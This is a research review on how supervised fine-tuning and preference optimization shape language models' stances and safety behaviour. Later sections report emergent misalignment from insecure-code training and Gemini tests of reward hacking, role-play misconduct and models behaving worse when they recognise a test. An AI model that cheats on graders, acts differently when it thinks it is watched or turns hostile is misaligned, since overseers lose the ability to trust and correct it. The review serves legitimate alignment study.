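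An answer can also take a stance after opening with a disclaimer. When asked whether schools should teach children about different gender identities, Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on WildChat generated a disclaimer that it had no opinions, followed by a statement that it is important for students to learn about gender diversity. One advantage of having a model read the whole answer is that it can detect such a stance, which a search for the phrase "as an AI" would miss.

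### Preference optimization on ordinary data

Bhatia and colleagues ran three preference optimization methods on their SFT models: PPO (proximal policy optimization), DPO and SimPO (simple preference optimization). PPO is the reinforcement learning step of the InstructGPT recipe. PPO and DPO both compare the model being trained with a copy of the SFT model, but SimPO does not. SimPO trains the model to give the better answer a higher average log-probability per token than the worse one, by at least a set margin $\gamma$.

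The researchers used two standard sets of about 61,000 pairs each, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, the latter made up of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. SFT on WildChat had made Llama-3-3B largely neutral on abortion, and its stances hardly changed under any of the three methods. The researchers describe the general result as "minimal to no value drift".

That description is stronger than the paper's figures support. In its table of results on three other topics, the climate change results show that SimPO moved the support share by 0.27, while SFT on WildChat didn't move any of Llama-3-3B's shares by more than 0.25. The abstract of the first version claims only that preference optimization "rarely re-aligns" values, which fits the evidence better.

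Stance labels for both preference datasets showed that the better and worse answers in a pair mostly took similar positions. This convincingly explains why the changes were small, since the pairs differed in length, tone and style and so provided little training signal for changing the model's position.

### Why the SFT model matters to later training

PPO maximizes reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the SFT model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This objective has an exact solution:

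$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ rescales the total to 1. The ideal result of preference training is thus the SFT model's own distribution, with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. If supportive, neutral and opposing answers earn the same rewards, the factors are equal and the stance shares stay as SFT left them. This is what one would expect from pairs that differ only in style.

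When the rewards do differ, the outcome still depends on the starting shares. If opposing answers earn 0.2 more than the others and $\beta$ is 0.2, their probability is multiplied by $e^1$, or about 2.7, before rescaling. Opposing answers that made up 4% of the total after SFT would rise to about 10%, while a 30% share would rise to about 54%. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the value Bhatia and colleagues used for PPO, the factor is $e^4$, or about 55, and even the 4% share would rise to about 69%.

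A smaller $\beta$ therefore allows more movement away from the SFT model. DPO's loss comes from solving the same formula for the reward, so $\beta$ should have the same effect there. Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect correctly for PPO, but they write that in DPO a smaller $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the SFT model, and that an experiment confirmed this. Their claim contradicts the DPO loss given earlier in their paper. A smaller $\beta$ might have that effect in a run that stopped well short of the optimum, because the initial gradient from each pair is proportional to $\beta$, but their description is not a safe guide to setting $\beta$.

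### Pairs that disagree

Bhatia and colleagues built new preference data to test whether the data or the methods had kept the stances stable. They took 9,453 prompts related to their topics from the standard datasets and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answer each one twice, once supporting a position and once opposing it. The supportive answer was the preferred one in every pair for one set of runs, and the opposing answer was preferred for the other.

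This table gives the change in the share of the preferred stance, averaged over the 11 topics from the paper's detailed results.

| SFT model | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B, WildChat | Support | 0.00 | +0.42 | +0.17 |
| Llama-3-3B, WildChat | Oppose | +0.05 | +0.49 | +0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B, WildChat | Support | −0.02 | +0.44 | +0.15 |
| Qwen3-4B, WildChat | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.23 | 0.00 |
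| Alpaca, model uncertain | Support | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| Alpaca, model uncertain | Oppose | +0.36 | +0.27 | +0.02 |

(The model is uncertain in the last two rows because the paper prints identical changes for Llama-3-3B and Qwen3-4B after Alpaca. At least one of the two sets must be a copying error.)

DPO could clearly override SFT. When Llama-3-3B had been fine-tuned on WildChat and the preferred answers in DPO opposed abortion, the share of its answers opposing abortion rose by 90 percentage points. At most 10% can therefore have opposed it before DPO, and at least 90% must have done so afterwards. This does not fit Bhatia and colleagues' description of DPO, in which it strengthens stances that the SFT model already favours and moves only partway towards those it doesn't, though Qwen3-4B does fit it.

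The paper's main example of a partial shift also contains a mistake. The text reports a change of 0.46 in *support* for immigration when the preferred answers opposed it, which would mean that DPO had moved the model against its training data. The detailed results show that opposition rose by 0.46, while the neutral share fell by 0.40 and support by 0.06.

A model can keep wording it learned in SFT even after its stance changes. After DPO on supportive answers, Llama-3-3B began a reply on abortion with "As an AI, I support the right to access". The phrase "As an AI" is WildChat's stock disclaimer, while the supportive stance came from DPO.

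PPO left the WildChat models almost unchanged in both sets of runs, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty. But after SFT on Alpaca, training on opposing answers with PPO raised the opposing share by 0.36 on average, more than DPO did, so the penalty can't be the whole explanation. PPO learns only from answers the model itself produces. A model that almost always declines to take a side rarely produces an opposing answer for the reward model to score highly, whereas the Alpaca models took sides more often. DPO doesn't have this problem because its dataset supplies the opposing answers. If this is right, SFT on mostly neutral data makes a model's neutrality much harder to change with PPO than with DPO.

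The differences between the methods may also come partly from their training settings. The learning rate for DPO was 1 × 10⁻⁵, 20 times the rate for PPO and SimPO. Bhatia and colleagues attribute SimPO's smaller changes to its margin, arguing that the training signal weakens once the better answer is far enough ahead. But varying the margin made little difference, and DPO's signal also weakens as the two answers separate. They tested different values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ but not of the learning rate, so SimPO's lower rate could account for much of the gap between SimPO and DPO.

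### How far to trust the labels and the sample

The researchers read a sample of 100 answers and found GPT-4o's stance labels consistent with human judgement. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of 25,000 answers. Two judges can still misread a topic in the same way, and the results suggest that this happened on at least two topics.

One topic given to the judge was just the word "racism". When DPO trained Llama-3-3B, already fine-tuned on WildChat, to prefer answers that opposed racism, the share of answers labelled as supporting it rose by 0.18. That share fell by 0.07 when the preferred answers supported racism. GPT-4o probably counted some anti-racist answers as support for the topic. Bhatia and colleagues also classed answers that defended traditional families and opposed non-traditional relationships as opposing "family and relationship values". Training the model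 to prefer these answers raised the support share by 0.18, perhaps because GPT-4o counted a defence of traditional families as support for family values. The results on immigration, abortion and the death penalty deserve more weight because those topics are clearer.

The four base models may provide less evidence than four independent models would. The reported drift times for the two Llama models match on many topics, and their drift magnitudes are nearly the same. Either the two models learned in almost exactly the same way, or some of the figures for one are copies of the other's. All four models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and OpenAI's models wrote the answers in both SFT datasets. Instruction data written by people, or by a teacher model that takes sides more often, might produce a different pattern.

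### Value changes in Olmo 3

A study of a released model gives less support to the idea that preference optimization leaves values unchanged. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels measured the values Olmo-3-7B-Instruct expressed after successive stages of its training. Safety-related values strengthened during SFT and weakened during DPO. *where do llm values come from*, a longer account of the same work, describes a test of 43,960 questions, repeated after pretraining, two stages of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The largest changes came during SFT and DPO.

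This agrees with Bhatia and colleagues about the importance of SFT but not about ordinary preference data. Olmo's DPO data counts as ordinary because its developers used it to build an assistant, not to test whether stances would move. The two studies are hard to compare because one measures a broad set of values and the other stances on 11 topics. Conmy and Engels also worked on a 2026 test of Gemini, which Bhatia and colleagues cite as a sign that SFT drives safety behaviour too.

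Sun and colleagues also predicted from the dataset alone how DPO would change Olmo's values. They compared differences in the model's internal activity on the DPO examples with directions that represent each value. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.74, where 1 would mean the prediction ranked all the changes correctly.

On closer inspection, they found that most of the change in DPO came from the model refusing less often, and that their method was probably detecting this simpler shift. In Bhatia and colleagues' scheme, a model that stopped refusing would give fewer neutral answers and more supportive or opposing ones, even if its opinions had stayed the same. To distinguish a change in opinion from a drop in refusals, a study would have to label refusals separately from answers that discuss both sides, then check whether the balance between support and opposition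 changes among the answers that take a position.

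## How much very small or narrow datasets change

Bhatia and colleagues' checkpoints were too far apart to show how few examples are enough to change a model. Other researchers have trained models on a thousand examples or fewer, or on a single task, and still changed how the models respond to almost everything. The two competing explanations are that SFT selects a behaviour the base model learned in pretraining but rarely shows, or that it adds a new one.

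### A thousand examples

The argument for selection goes back to LIMA, a dataset of 1,030 examples that Zhou and colleagues published in 2023. They got strong results by fine-tuning on those examples alone and proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment only teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users.

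*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) criticizes the hypothesis for leaving terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined. Supporters of the hypothesis have cited different kinds of evidence, such as how few examples a model needs and how few of its parameters have to change. Critics, including Lambert, have taken it to mean that performance on a task should level off very quickly. The paper restates the hypothesis in terms of information and finds that adapting a pretrained model to a task often takes only kilobytes of information. But such a small change can still matter a great deal to users. For example, one bit can specify whether an assistant should support or oppose a policy.

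An idealized example shows why selection might need so few examples. Suppose a base model behaves like a mixture of two writers. When shown a question, one answers it and the other continues with more questions, and the answering writer has a 1% share. If each training answer is ten times as likely to come from the answering writer, Bayes' rule gives the odds in that writer's favour after $n$ answers as

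$$\frac{0.01}{0.99} \times 10^n$$

The answering writer's share is 50% after two answers, 91% after three and 99% after four. The exact numbers don't carry over to real training, because gradient descent is not Bayesian updating. But the examples only had to distinguish the two writers, because the answering writer already knew how to answer. If that writer's share had started at zero, no number of examples would have raised it, and training would have had to add the behaviour.

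### Answers without instructions

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B on the answers from the LIMA dataset, replacing each instruction with an empty string. This method, called response tuning, can teach a model what answers look like but not which answer belongs to which instruction.

They also fine-tuned the same base models on five narrow tasks, with 374 to 1,000 examples each. They compared every model with one that had ordinary SFT on LIMA. For this they used AlpacaEval, in which a language model picks the better of two answers and the win rate is adjusted for answer length. A 50% win rate would mean the two models were equally good.

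| Training data | Llama-2-7B win rate (%) | OLMo-7B win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| LIMA answers only | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| Grade-school maths problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

Response tuning was nearly as good as ordinary SFT, although its training data contained no separate instructions. Fewer than 10% of LIMA answers begin by restating the question, and OLMo's win rate was 43.3% after those restatements were removed, so they are unlikely to explain the result.

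A test on the base models supports selection more directly. Base Llama-2-7B assigned a higher probability to the right answer to an instruction than to an answer to a different instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after SFT. So the base model could already match answers to instructions, but it gave other kinds of text a higher probability than any answer.

Developers increasingly include instruction data in pretraining, which would make these results less surprising. Hewitt and colleagues can't rule this out for Llama 2, but OLMo's developers did not intentionally include any. Ordinary web text still contains many questions followed by answers, and under the selection view, the ability comes from these.

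### Training on one task

The poetry model sometimes replied in ordinary prose, as it did when asked how US states got their names. The maths model also gave ordinary answers to most instructions, but they often ended with four hash signs and a number, as the solutions in its training data do. It adopted the full style of the training data only for instructions that closely resembled maths problems.

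Selection explains the ordinary prose, since the poetry dataset contained none. The stray hash signs look more like something that training added. The chess models were the exception, writing chess games in response to almost every instruction. Hewitt and colleagues suggest this may be because chess games begin with so few different moves. In the example of the two writers, a list of moves would be weak evidence that its writer also answers questions.

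The narrow models were still much worse than models with ordinary SFT. OLMo's 10.4% after training on Python is close to the level the researchers associate with a bare minimum of reasonable responses.

### Three rules instead of training

Hewitt and colleagues then wrote rules by hand to turn a base model into one that follows instructions, without any training. At each position, the rules give every token $w$ a score $r(w, x)$ that depends on the text so far, $x$, and the new probability is

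$$p(w \mid x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, e^{r(w,x)}$$

There are three rules, whose weights Hewitt explains in a post with the same title:

1. The score of the token that ends the response rises steadily, from 0 at the start to 15 at the 250th token.
2. Fifteen words and symbols get a fixed change in score at every position. Most of the examples are reductions, such as −4 for the left angle bracket, which base models copy from the chat template, and lower scores for "I" and "should".
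3. Any token already in the response loses 1.5.

The third rule multiplies the probability of a repeated token by about 0.22 relative to that of an unused one. The first rule is much stronger. At the 125th token, its score for ending the response is 7.5, which multiplies the probability of ending by about 1,800 relative to other tokens. If the base model had a 0.1% chance of stopping there and the other rules made no difference, the first rule would raise that chance to 64%.

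With all three rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of its comparisons with the LIMA model. Its win rate fell to 10.4% without the first rule, 16.3% without the second and 14.3% without the third. The rules take about 20 lines of Python. Their scores don't depend on what the instruction asks, so the base model must supply the connection between question and answer. Hewitt doubts that fine-tuning on one task teaches a model these particular rules, but the results show that a simple change is enough to make a base model follow instructions.

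Simple changes like these could also affect stance. For example, a model that rarely uses "I" or "should" may state fewer opinions. The researchers measured only helpfulness, so they did not test this.

### Refusing without seeing a harmful request

Refusals are a harder test of selection, because a model has to decide which requests to refuse. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) added up to 500 refusals to sets of 1,000 ordinary answers. They fine-tuned some models on the answers alone and others on answers paired with their instructions. For models trained with 500 refusals, the table shows how often they refused unsafe requests (averaged over four tests) and harmless requests worded to resemble unsafe ones.

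| Model and other answers | Unsafe, paired (%) | Unsafe, answers only (%) | Harmless, paired (%) | Harmless, answers only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, Alpaca | 92 | 88 | 28 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LIMA | 77 | 85 | 13 | 29 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | 89 | 49 | 24 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B, LIMA | 69 | 41 | 9 | 4 |

Mistral-7B, trained on LIMA answers without the questions, refused 41% of unsafe requests and 4% of harmless ones. A third of the training answers were refusals, so a model that copied that frequency regardless of the request would have refused about 33% of each kind. Mistral-7B had learned to refuse selectively without training on any unsafe requests. The refusals probably helped, since many mention the specific act being refused, such as harming animals, and a base model can connect that to a matching request.

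But pairing made a large difference for Mistral. An and colleagues found that the gap between the two methods shrank as models got larger in the Gemma family, but size can't fully explain the gap, because Mistral-7B is much closer in size to Gemma-2-9B than to the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. More refusals didn't reliably help either. When the researchers increased the number of refusals in the LIMA answers from 100 to 500, Mistral's refusal rate on unsafe requests fell from 60% to 41%. The selection view would need to explain why base models differ so much in what response tuning can bring out.

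### Style changes quickly and facts slowly

If SFT selects from what a model already has, it should shift style faster than it teaches new facts. Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, measured these changes separately. They trained GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models on up to a million biomedical abstracts. They used next-token training on plain text, without instructions, but with the same kind of loss as SFT.

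To measure style, they had ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 abstracts in a casual style while keeping the content the same. The model's preference for academic over casual style is then the average difference in log-probability between the two versions:

$$\log \frac{p(\text{academic})}{p(\text{casual})} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[\log p(x_i^{\text{academic}}) - \log p(x_i^{\text{casual}})\right]$$

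Suppose that before training, the average log-probability is −200 for the academic versions and −210 for the casual ones, and that after training, these become −180 and −205. Both versions have become more likely, but the preference for academic style has grown from 10 to 25. Zhang and Wu measured topic and facts in the same way with other rewrites, for example by replacing true statements with false ones.

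The preferences for biomedical topics and academic style accounted for most of the change in loss. They were strongest in the first ten tokens of a text, where the models learned them from the first 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts. Later in a text, they were much weaker but kept growing as training continued. The models learned facts more slowly and about equally at every position in the text.

The models also needed far more capacity to learn facts than to shift topic and style. With LoRA, which trained only a few hundredths of a percent as many parameters as the full model has, topic and style shifted almost as much as with full fine-tuning, but the models learned far fewer facts from the larger datasets. SFT can therefore add knowledge as well as select a style, but it adds knowledge more slowly.

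The effect on early tokens matters for a model's defaults because the opening of an answer often determines its form. For example, a neutral answer is much more likely after an opening such as "As an AI". Zhang and Wu did not test opinions, so their results don't establish whether stances shift as quickly as style.

### What matters across a thousand runs

Many of these results come from two or three models. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, trained 1,070 models from 12 base models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their ten datasets covered general instructions, code, maths and older language-processing tasks, and most runs used 1,000 examples from each.

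For three of the base models, fine-tuning on 20,000 examples instead of 1,000 did not consistently improve accuracy. This supports Zhou and colleagues' claim that small datasets can be enough. But with 1,000 examples from each dataset, LIMA produced smaller gains than random samples of Alpaca and UltraChat, which does not support the idea that careful curation made LIMA especially effective.

The best predictor of improvement was the training data's perplexity under the base model. For a text of $n$ tokens,

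$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})\right)$$

Perplexity is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 have a perplexity of about 2.2. Datasets with low perplexity generally led to larger gains, and perplexity predicted those gains better than the length of the examples or how closely their topics matched the test. We would expect this from selection, since the model was already fairly likely to give low-perplexity answers. But with only ten datasets, perplexity may partly be a proxy for something else, such as whether a chatbot wrote the answers.

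Choosing data by perplexity could also have a drawback that the benchmarks didn't measure. A dataset of the base model's own most likely answers would have very low perplexity, but training on it can make a model overconfident and reduce its coverage, as the arithmetic of the SFT loss showed.

Harada and colleagues also found that weight changes were largest near the output, while those about 60% of the way through the network correlated most strongly with better performance. On a two-dimensional map of answer probabilities, the models clustered far more by base model than by training data, and runs on different data moved towards a common region during training. This suggests that SFT produces similar changes whatever the dataset, but such maps distort distances, so the benchmark results are stronger evidence.

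### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on narrow data can have harmful effects well outside the data's subject. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned aligned assistants on about 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight selected open-ended questions, while the original model gave none.

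*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the effect as most pronounced in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the researchers trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The second control is especially informative because it kept the insecure code and changed only the reason for writing it. In terms of the two-writer example, flawed code that nobody asked for more likely comes from a malicious writer than a helpful one, but either might write it for a security class.

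In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues introduced new datasets for studying emergent misalignment, including bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. They note that experts surveyed before Betley and colleagues published their result found it highly unexpected. This research starts mainly from assistants that are already post-trained, so it shows how narrow SFT can change an aligned model's defaults, not what a first round of SFT does to a base model.

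### Why the broad change is easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice usually becomes misaligned more broadly, though it could learn to give bad advice only on medical questions. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. Both the broad and the narrow behavior can fit the data, because all the training questions are medical. The narrow behavior also requires the model to learn to limit the bad advice to medicine, which doesn't help it fit the data.

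The post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes an attempt to train models to give bad medical advice without also giving misaligned answers to general questions. Adding good advice on other subjects to the training data did not achieve this. Training succeeded only when the loss included a KL divergence penalty for changing the model's behaviour in other domains.

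They then compared the two solutions in three ways:

- For a parameter change of a given size, the general solution reduced the training loss more.
- Small random changes to the general solution increased the training loss less.
- For a parameter change of a given size, the general solution changed the model's predictions on pretraining text more.

The third result links the effect to pretraining. It suggests that the general solution uses a distinction that already matters for predicting ordinary text, such as the difference between well-meaning and malicious writers. However, Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that their measures have little theoretical basis, and that they didn't test whether the measures predict new cases or run any pretraining experiments.

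*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes a pretraining experiment in an artificial setting, where each task had a normal and a misaligned version. The researchers varied how much of the misaligned version a model saw in pretraining, then fine-tuned it for eight steps on the misaligned version of one task. For a hard task, misalignment spread further when the model had seen more of the misaligned version, with the spread rising from about 0.20 to 0.37 relative to the change on the trained task. Pretraining exposure made little difference for an easy task.

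### A general character or similarity to the training data

One explanation of emergent misalignment is that SFT selects a malicious persona that the model learned from pretraining text. Soligo and colleagues found a direction in the models' internal activity that produced misaligned behaviour when added and reduced it when removed. Directions from models trained on different datasets had cosine similarities above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction.

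Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue against a general persona as the explanation for emergent misalignment. They measured how far 822 test prompts were from the fine-tuning data in the model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, models gave more harmful answers to prompts that had been closer to the data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, similarly report that activity before narrow fine-tuning can predict alignment scores after it.

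The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any one prompt. Li and colleagues computed it from average scores for groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the variation between prompts, and they reported the result from the layer of each model that worked best. For the three advice datasets, prompts near the training data were also more open-ended, which may make harmful answers more likely. The insecure-code dataset did not have this problem.

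They also found results that a single shared direction can't explain. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised that rate to 15.3%.

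Their case against personas is weaker. They told the original models to act maliciously and found no overall relationship between harmfulness and distance from the fine-tuning data, with an average correlation of −0.08. But the correlation varied widely between models. For Olmo, it was −0.66 with the malicious prompt and −0.65 after fine-tuning. A persona that becomes stronger on prompts similar to the training data would also produce the pattern they found.

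The format of the data also matters. Rewriting the same content in another format reduced misalignment by about half on average. Turning medical advice into code reduced it, as the paper's theory predicts. Turning insecure code into advice also reduced it, even though advice is closer in form to the test questions, so how far the training format is from the test questions doesn't by itself explain the result.

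Small details of the data can also make misalignment look easier to reverse than it is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once. Most of this apparent realignment came from differences in response length. After the researchers removed those differences, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

### Traces in a model's activity

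Narrow fine-tuning can also change a model's internal activity on text unrelated to the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder and colleagues ran models on random text before and after narrow fine-tuning and compared their internal activity on the first few tokens. When they added the difference to a model's activity, the model wrote text resembling the fine-tuning data. They tested models that included some with emergent misalignment and some trained on false facts.

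These traces look more like additions than selections, because they carry the subject of the fine-tuning dataset into unrelated text. Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes them, and mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data largely removed them. They therefore caution that models trained on such artificial, single-subject datasets may be poor substitutes for models given ordinary chat training, which uses much more varied data. Emergent misalignment may likewise be a poor guide to how strongly ordinary SFT changes a model.

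### Where selection and addition both fall short

Selection explains why a model trained on poems became better at answering questions about US states and why one trained on flawed code became hostile in conversation. Addition alone doesn't predict either result, because the training data didn't contain those behaviours. But selection alone doesn't predict the maths model's hash signs or the slow learning of biomedical facts. For most of the small datasets here, selection explains the broad change in behaviour and addition explains what is specific to the dataset.

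Neither explains how unstable the selected behaviour can be. Li and colleagues took eight questions and added one or a few random tokens to the end of each, making 200 versions per question. They sampled 30 answers to each version from models with emergent misalignment. Depending on the model, average harmfulness varied by 52 to 74 points between versions of the same question, on a scale of 0 to 100. If fine-tuning had selected a stable malicious character, or taught the model a rule to give bad advice, a meaningless token should not change the answers that much.

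A direction that the researchers had fitted on other prompts predicted part of the variation, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, so it was not just noise. Even so, a test with one fixed wording per question could make a narrowly fine-tuned model look almost harmless or severely misaligned, depending on a token that no user would think mattered.

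## Tests on a production model: Gemini after SFT alone

Bhatia and colleagues found that SFT had the largest effect on the stances of four small open models. *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, a 2026 post by Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, reports a similar result for two large, publicly used models. The team tested safety-related behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, and did not measure calibration, coverage or stance balance.

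### Stopping after SFT

The researchers took the pretraining-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, ran SFT on Gemini's own instruction data and stopped there. They compared these models with the production versions, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's tests included the following, mostly graded by language models:

- **Alignment dilemmas.** Each prompt put the model in a situation with a right and a wrong decision. The graders counted wrong decisions and signs that the model had recognized the prompt as a test.
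- **Refusals.** The team measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests, and how often they refused harmless requests that looked harmful.
- **Reward hacking.** The models had to speed up a program, with a timing script they could not edit as the judge. The graders counted how often they cheated.
- **Ordinary use.** The models answered 50,000 anonymized prompts from free users of AI Studio, Google's site for developers, and the graders looked for several unwanted behaviours.

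The SFT-only and production models scored similarly throughout, which surprised the team. They concluded that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties, so SFT is a good stage at which to change them. They limit this claim to Gemini and warn that it may not hold for later Gemini models.

This comparison removes only the later stages of training, which makes it better than comparing a base model with a finished assistant. But it can't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining. The experiment supports the post's text, which attributes the results to pretraining and SFT together, but not its title, which attributes them to SFT. One reader asked how the models scored after pretraining alone. Those scores would help, but they would be hard to interpret because base models are poor at understanding instructions, which was also a problem in the political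 surveys.

Other readers asked whether the team had used the same data and settings as the production SFT stage, and whether "SFT" covered everything trained with the next-token loss. Another suggested that Google might be bad at reinforcement learning for safety. If so, the result would show that Gemini's later training changed little, but better reinforcement learning could still change more.

The comparison on user prompts is also less sensitive than its size suggests, because the team expects many of the graders' positives to be false. Suppose a behaviour appears in 1% of one model's answers and 0.5% of the other's, and the grader catches every case but also flags 2% of the answers without it. The measured rates would be about 3.0% and 2.5%, so a rate that is actually twice as high would appear only about one-fifth higher.

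### Why removing bad examples might fail

If SFT causes an unwanted trait, the obvious remedy is to remove the examples that show it. In a second post, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026), the Google DeepMind team reports that this often works surprisingly poorly and considers several explanations:

- **Mild examples.** Some examples show the trait too faintly for a filter to catch, and the model generalizes from them to stronger forms.
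- **Subliminal learning.** The teacher model's answers carry the trait even when their content has nothing to do with it.
- **A persona.** The model infers what sort of assistant would write the training answers, and that assistant also has the trait. It might have learned about this character in pretraining, or it might work it out from the SFT data.
- **The prompts.** The SFT prompts may not show how to behave in the test situation, so the model falls back on its pretraining. Alternatively, an odd selection of prompts may itself make the model generalize strangely.
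- **Pretraining.** The trait is fixed before SFT begins, and no instruction data would remove it.

The team studied three traits. The first is doubt about the date. When asked to summarize documents from 2026, Gemini sometimes objects that it can't be 2026. The researchers count these objections in the model's reasoning and answers across 800 such requests. The second is misconduct in a contrived role-play, in which the model acts as an AI agent with an opportunity to do something plainly unethical. The third is negative emotion. The researchers repeatedly tell the model that it is wrong, and a grader rates the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.

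### One set of prompts and four sets of answers

To find the source of a trait, the team compares two SFT pipelines, one that produces the trait and one that doesn't, and swaps parts between them. They call this post-training diffing. Here the pipelines were those of Gemini 3 Flash and OLMo 3, the open model. After its own SFT, Flash had all three traits and OLMo did not. (OLMo's good conduct in the role-play proves little, because it almost never noticed the opportunity for misconduct.)

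The researchers drew 10,000 random prompts from OLMo's SFT data and made four training sets from them. The first kept OLMo's original answers, which came from the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The other three used new answers to the same prompts from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, with one model per set. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the Gemini 3 Flash base model on each set.

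Flash still doubted the date and misbehaved in the role-play when fine-tuned on Gemini's answers, but not when fine-tuned on the other teachers' answers. The base model and prompts were the same in every run, so the answers must have caused most of the difference. This weakens the explanation that pretraining determines these two traits. OLMo's prompts with Gemini's answers were enough to produce both traits, so Gemini's own SFT prompts aren't needed.

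The students' scores generally rose and fell with their teachers' scores, but only loosely. Students doubted the date less often than their teachers did and misbehaved more often in the role-play. The team takes this as evidence that students don't simply copy every trait.

It is unclear how distinctive the date trait is. A reader of Google DeepMind's post ran a quick test and found that two of Google's open Gemma models expressed doubt about the date, but not much more than a Qwen model did.

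### Swapping answers and dropping prompts

To find the examples responsible, the researchers picked out the 734 prompts for which either Gemini's answer or OLMo's original answer mentioned a date. They then trained Flash on mixtures that treated those prompts differently from the rest.

The model doubted the date when it was trained on Gemini's answers to the date prompts and OLMo's answers to everything else, and did not when the sources were swapped. So the 734 date prompts, 7% of the total, could determine whether the model doubted the date. But when the team dropped those prompts and kept Gemini's answers to the other 9,266, the doubt hardly changed.

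The model still acquired the trait from Gemini's other answers after the date prompts were removed, so the team goes too far in calling those prompts necessary as well as sufficient for the trait. Removing the trait required a different teacher's answers to the date prompts.

The role-play followed the same pattern with 540 prompts on which either model had played a role. The team thinks that Gemini misbehaves in the test because it readily takes on roles, and that a student which learns this readiness also learns the misconduct. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, which covers the work of Shah and Farquhar's safety team, gives some support for this reading (Shah and Farquhar, 2026). It describes evaluations in which Gemini behaved worse when it recognized a test, because it treated the test as a test of strategic ability.

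Misconduct was much easier to introduce than doubt about the date. Almost every subset of Gemini's answers increased misconduct, even the answers to 89 safety prompts that one of the models had refused, which made up less than 1% of the data. But the misconduct results were noisier, and the team describes the results as preliminary.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that good conduct in the training answers isn't enough. The researchers tried to reduce similar misconduct in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 by running SFT on about 10,000 transcripts of scenarios much like the test. A language model had checked that the assistant behaved well in all of them. Average misconduct over three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, it fell to about 3%. Both datasets contained the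 good behaviour, so the difference came from how the answers presented it.

### A persona or ordinary generalization

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers one explanation for the date results. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer. This would also explain emergent misalignment.

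In the two-writer example from the section on small datasets, each answer multiplies the odds in favour of one writer. In logarithms, the evidence adds up:

$$\ln \frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \ln \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} + \sum_i \ln \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, A)}{P(y_i \mid x_i, B)}$$

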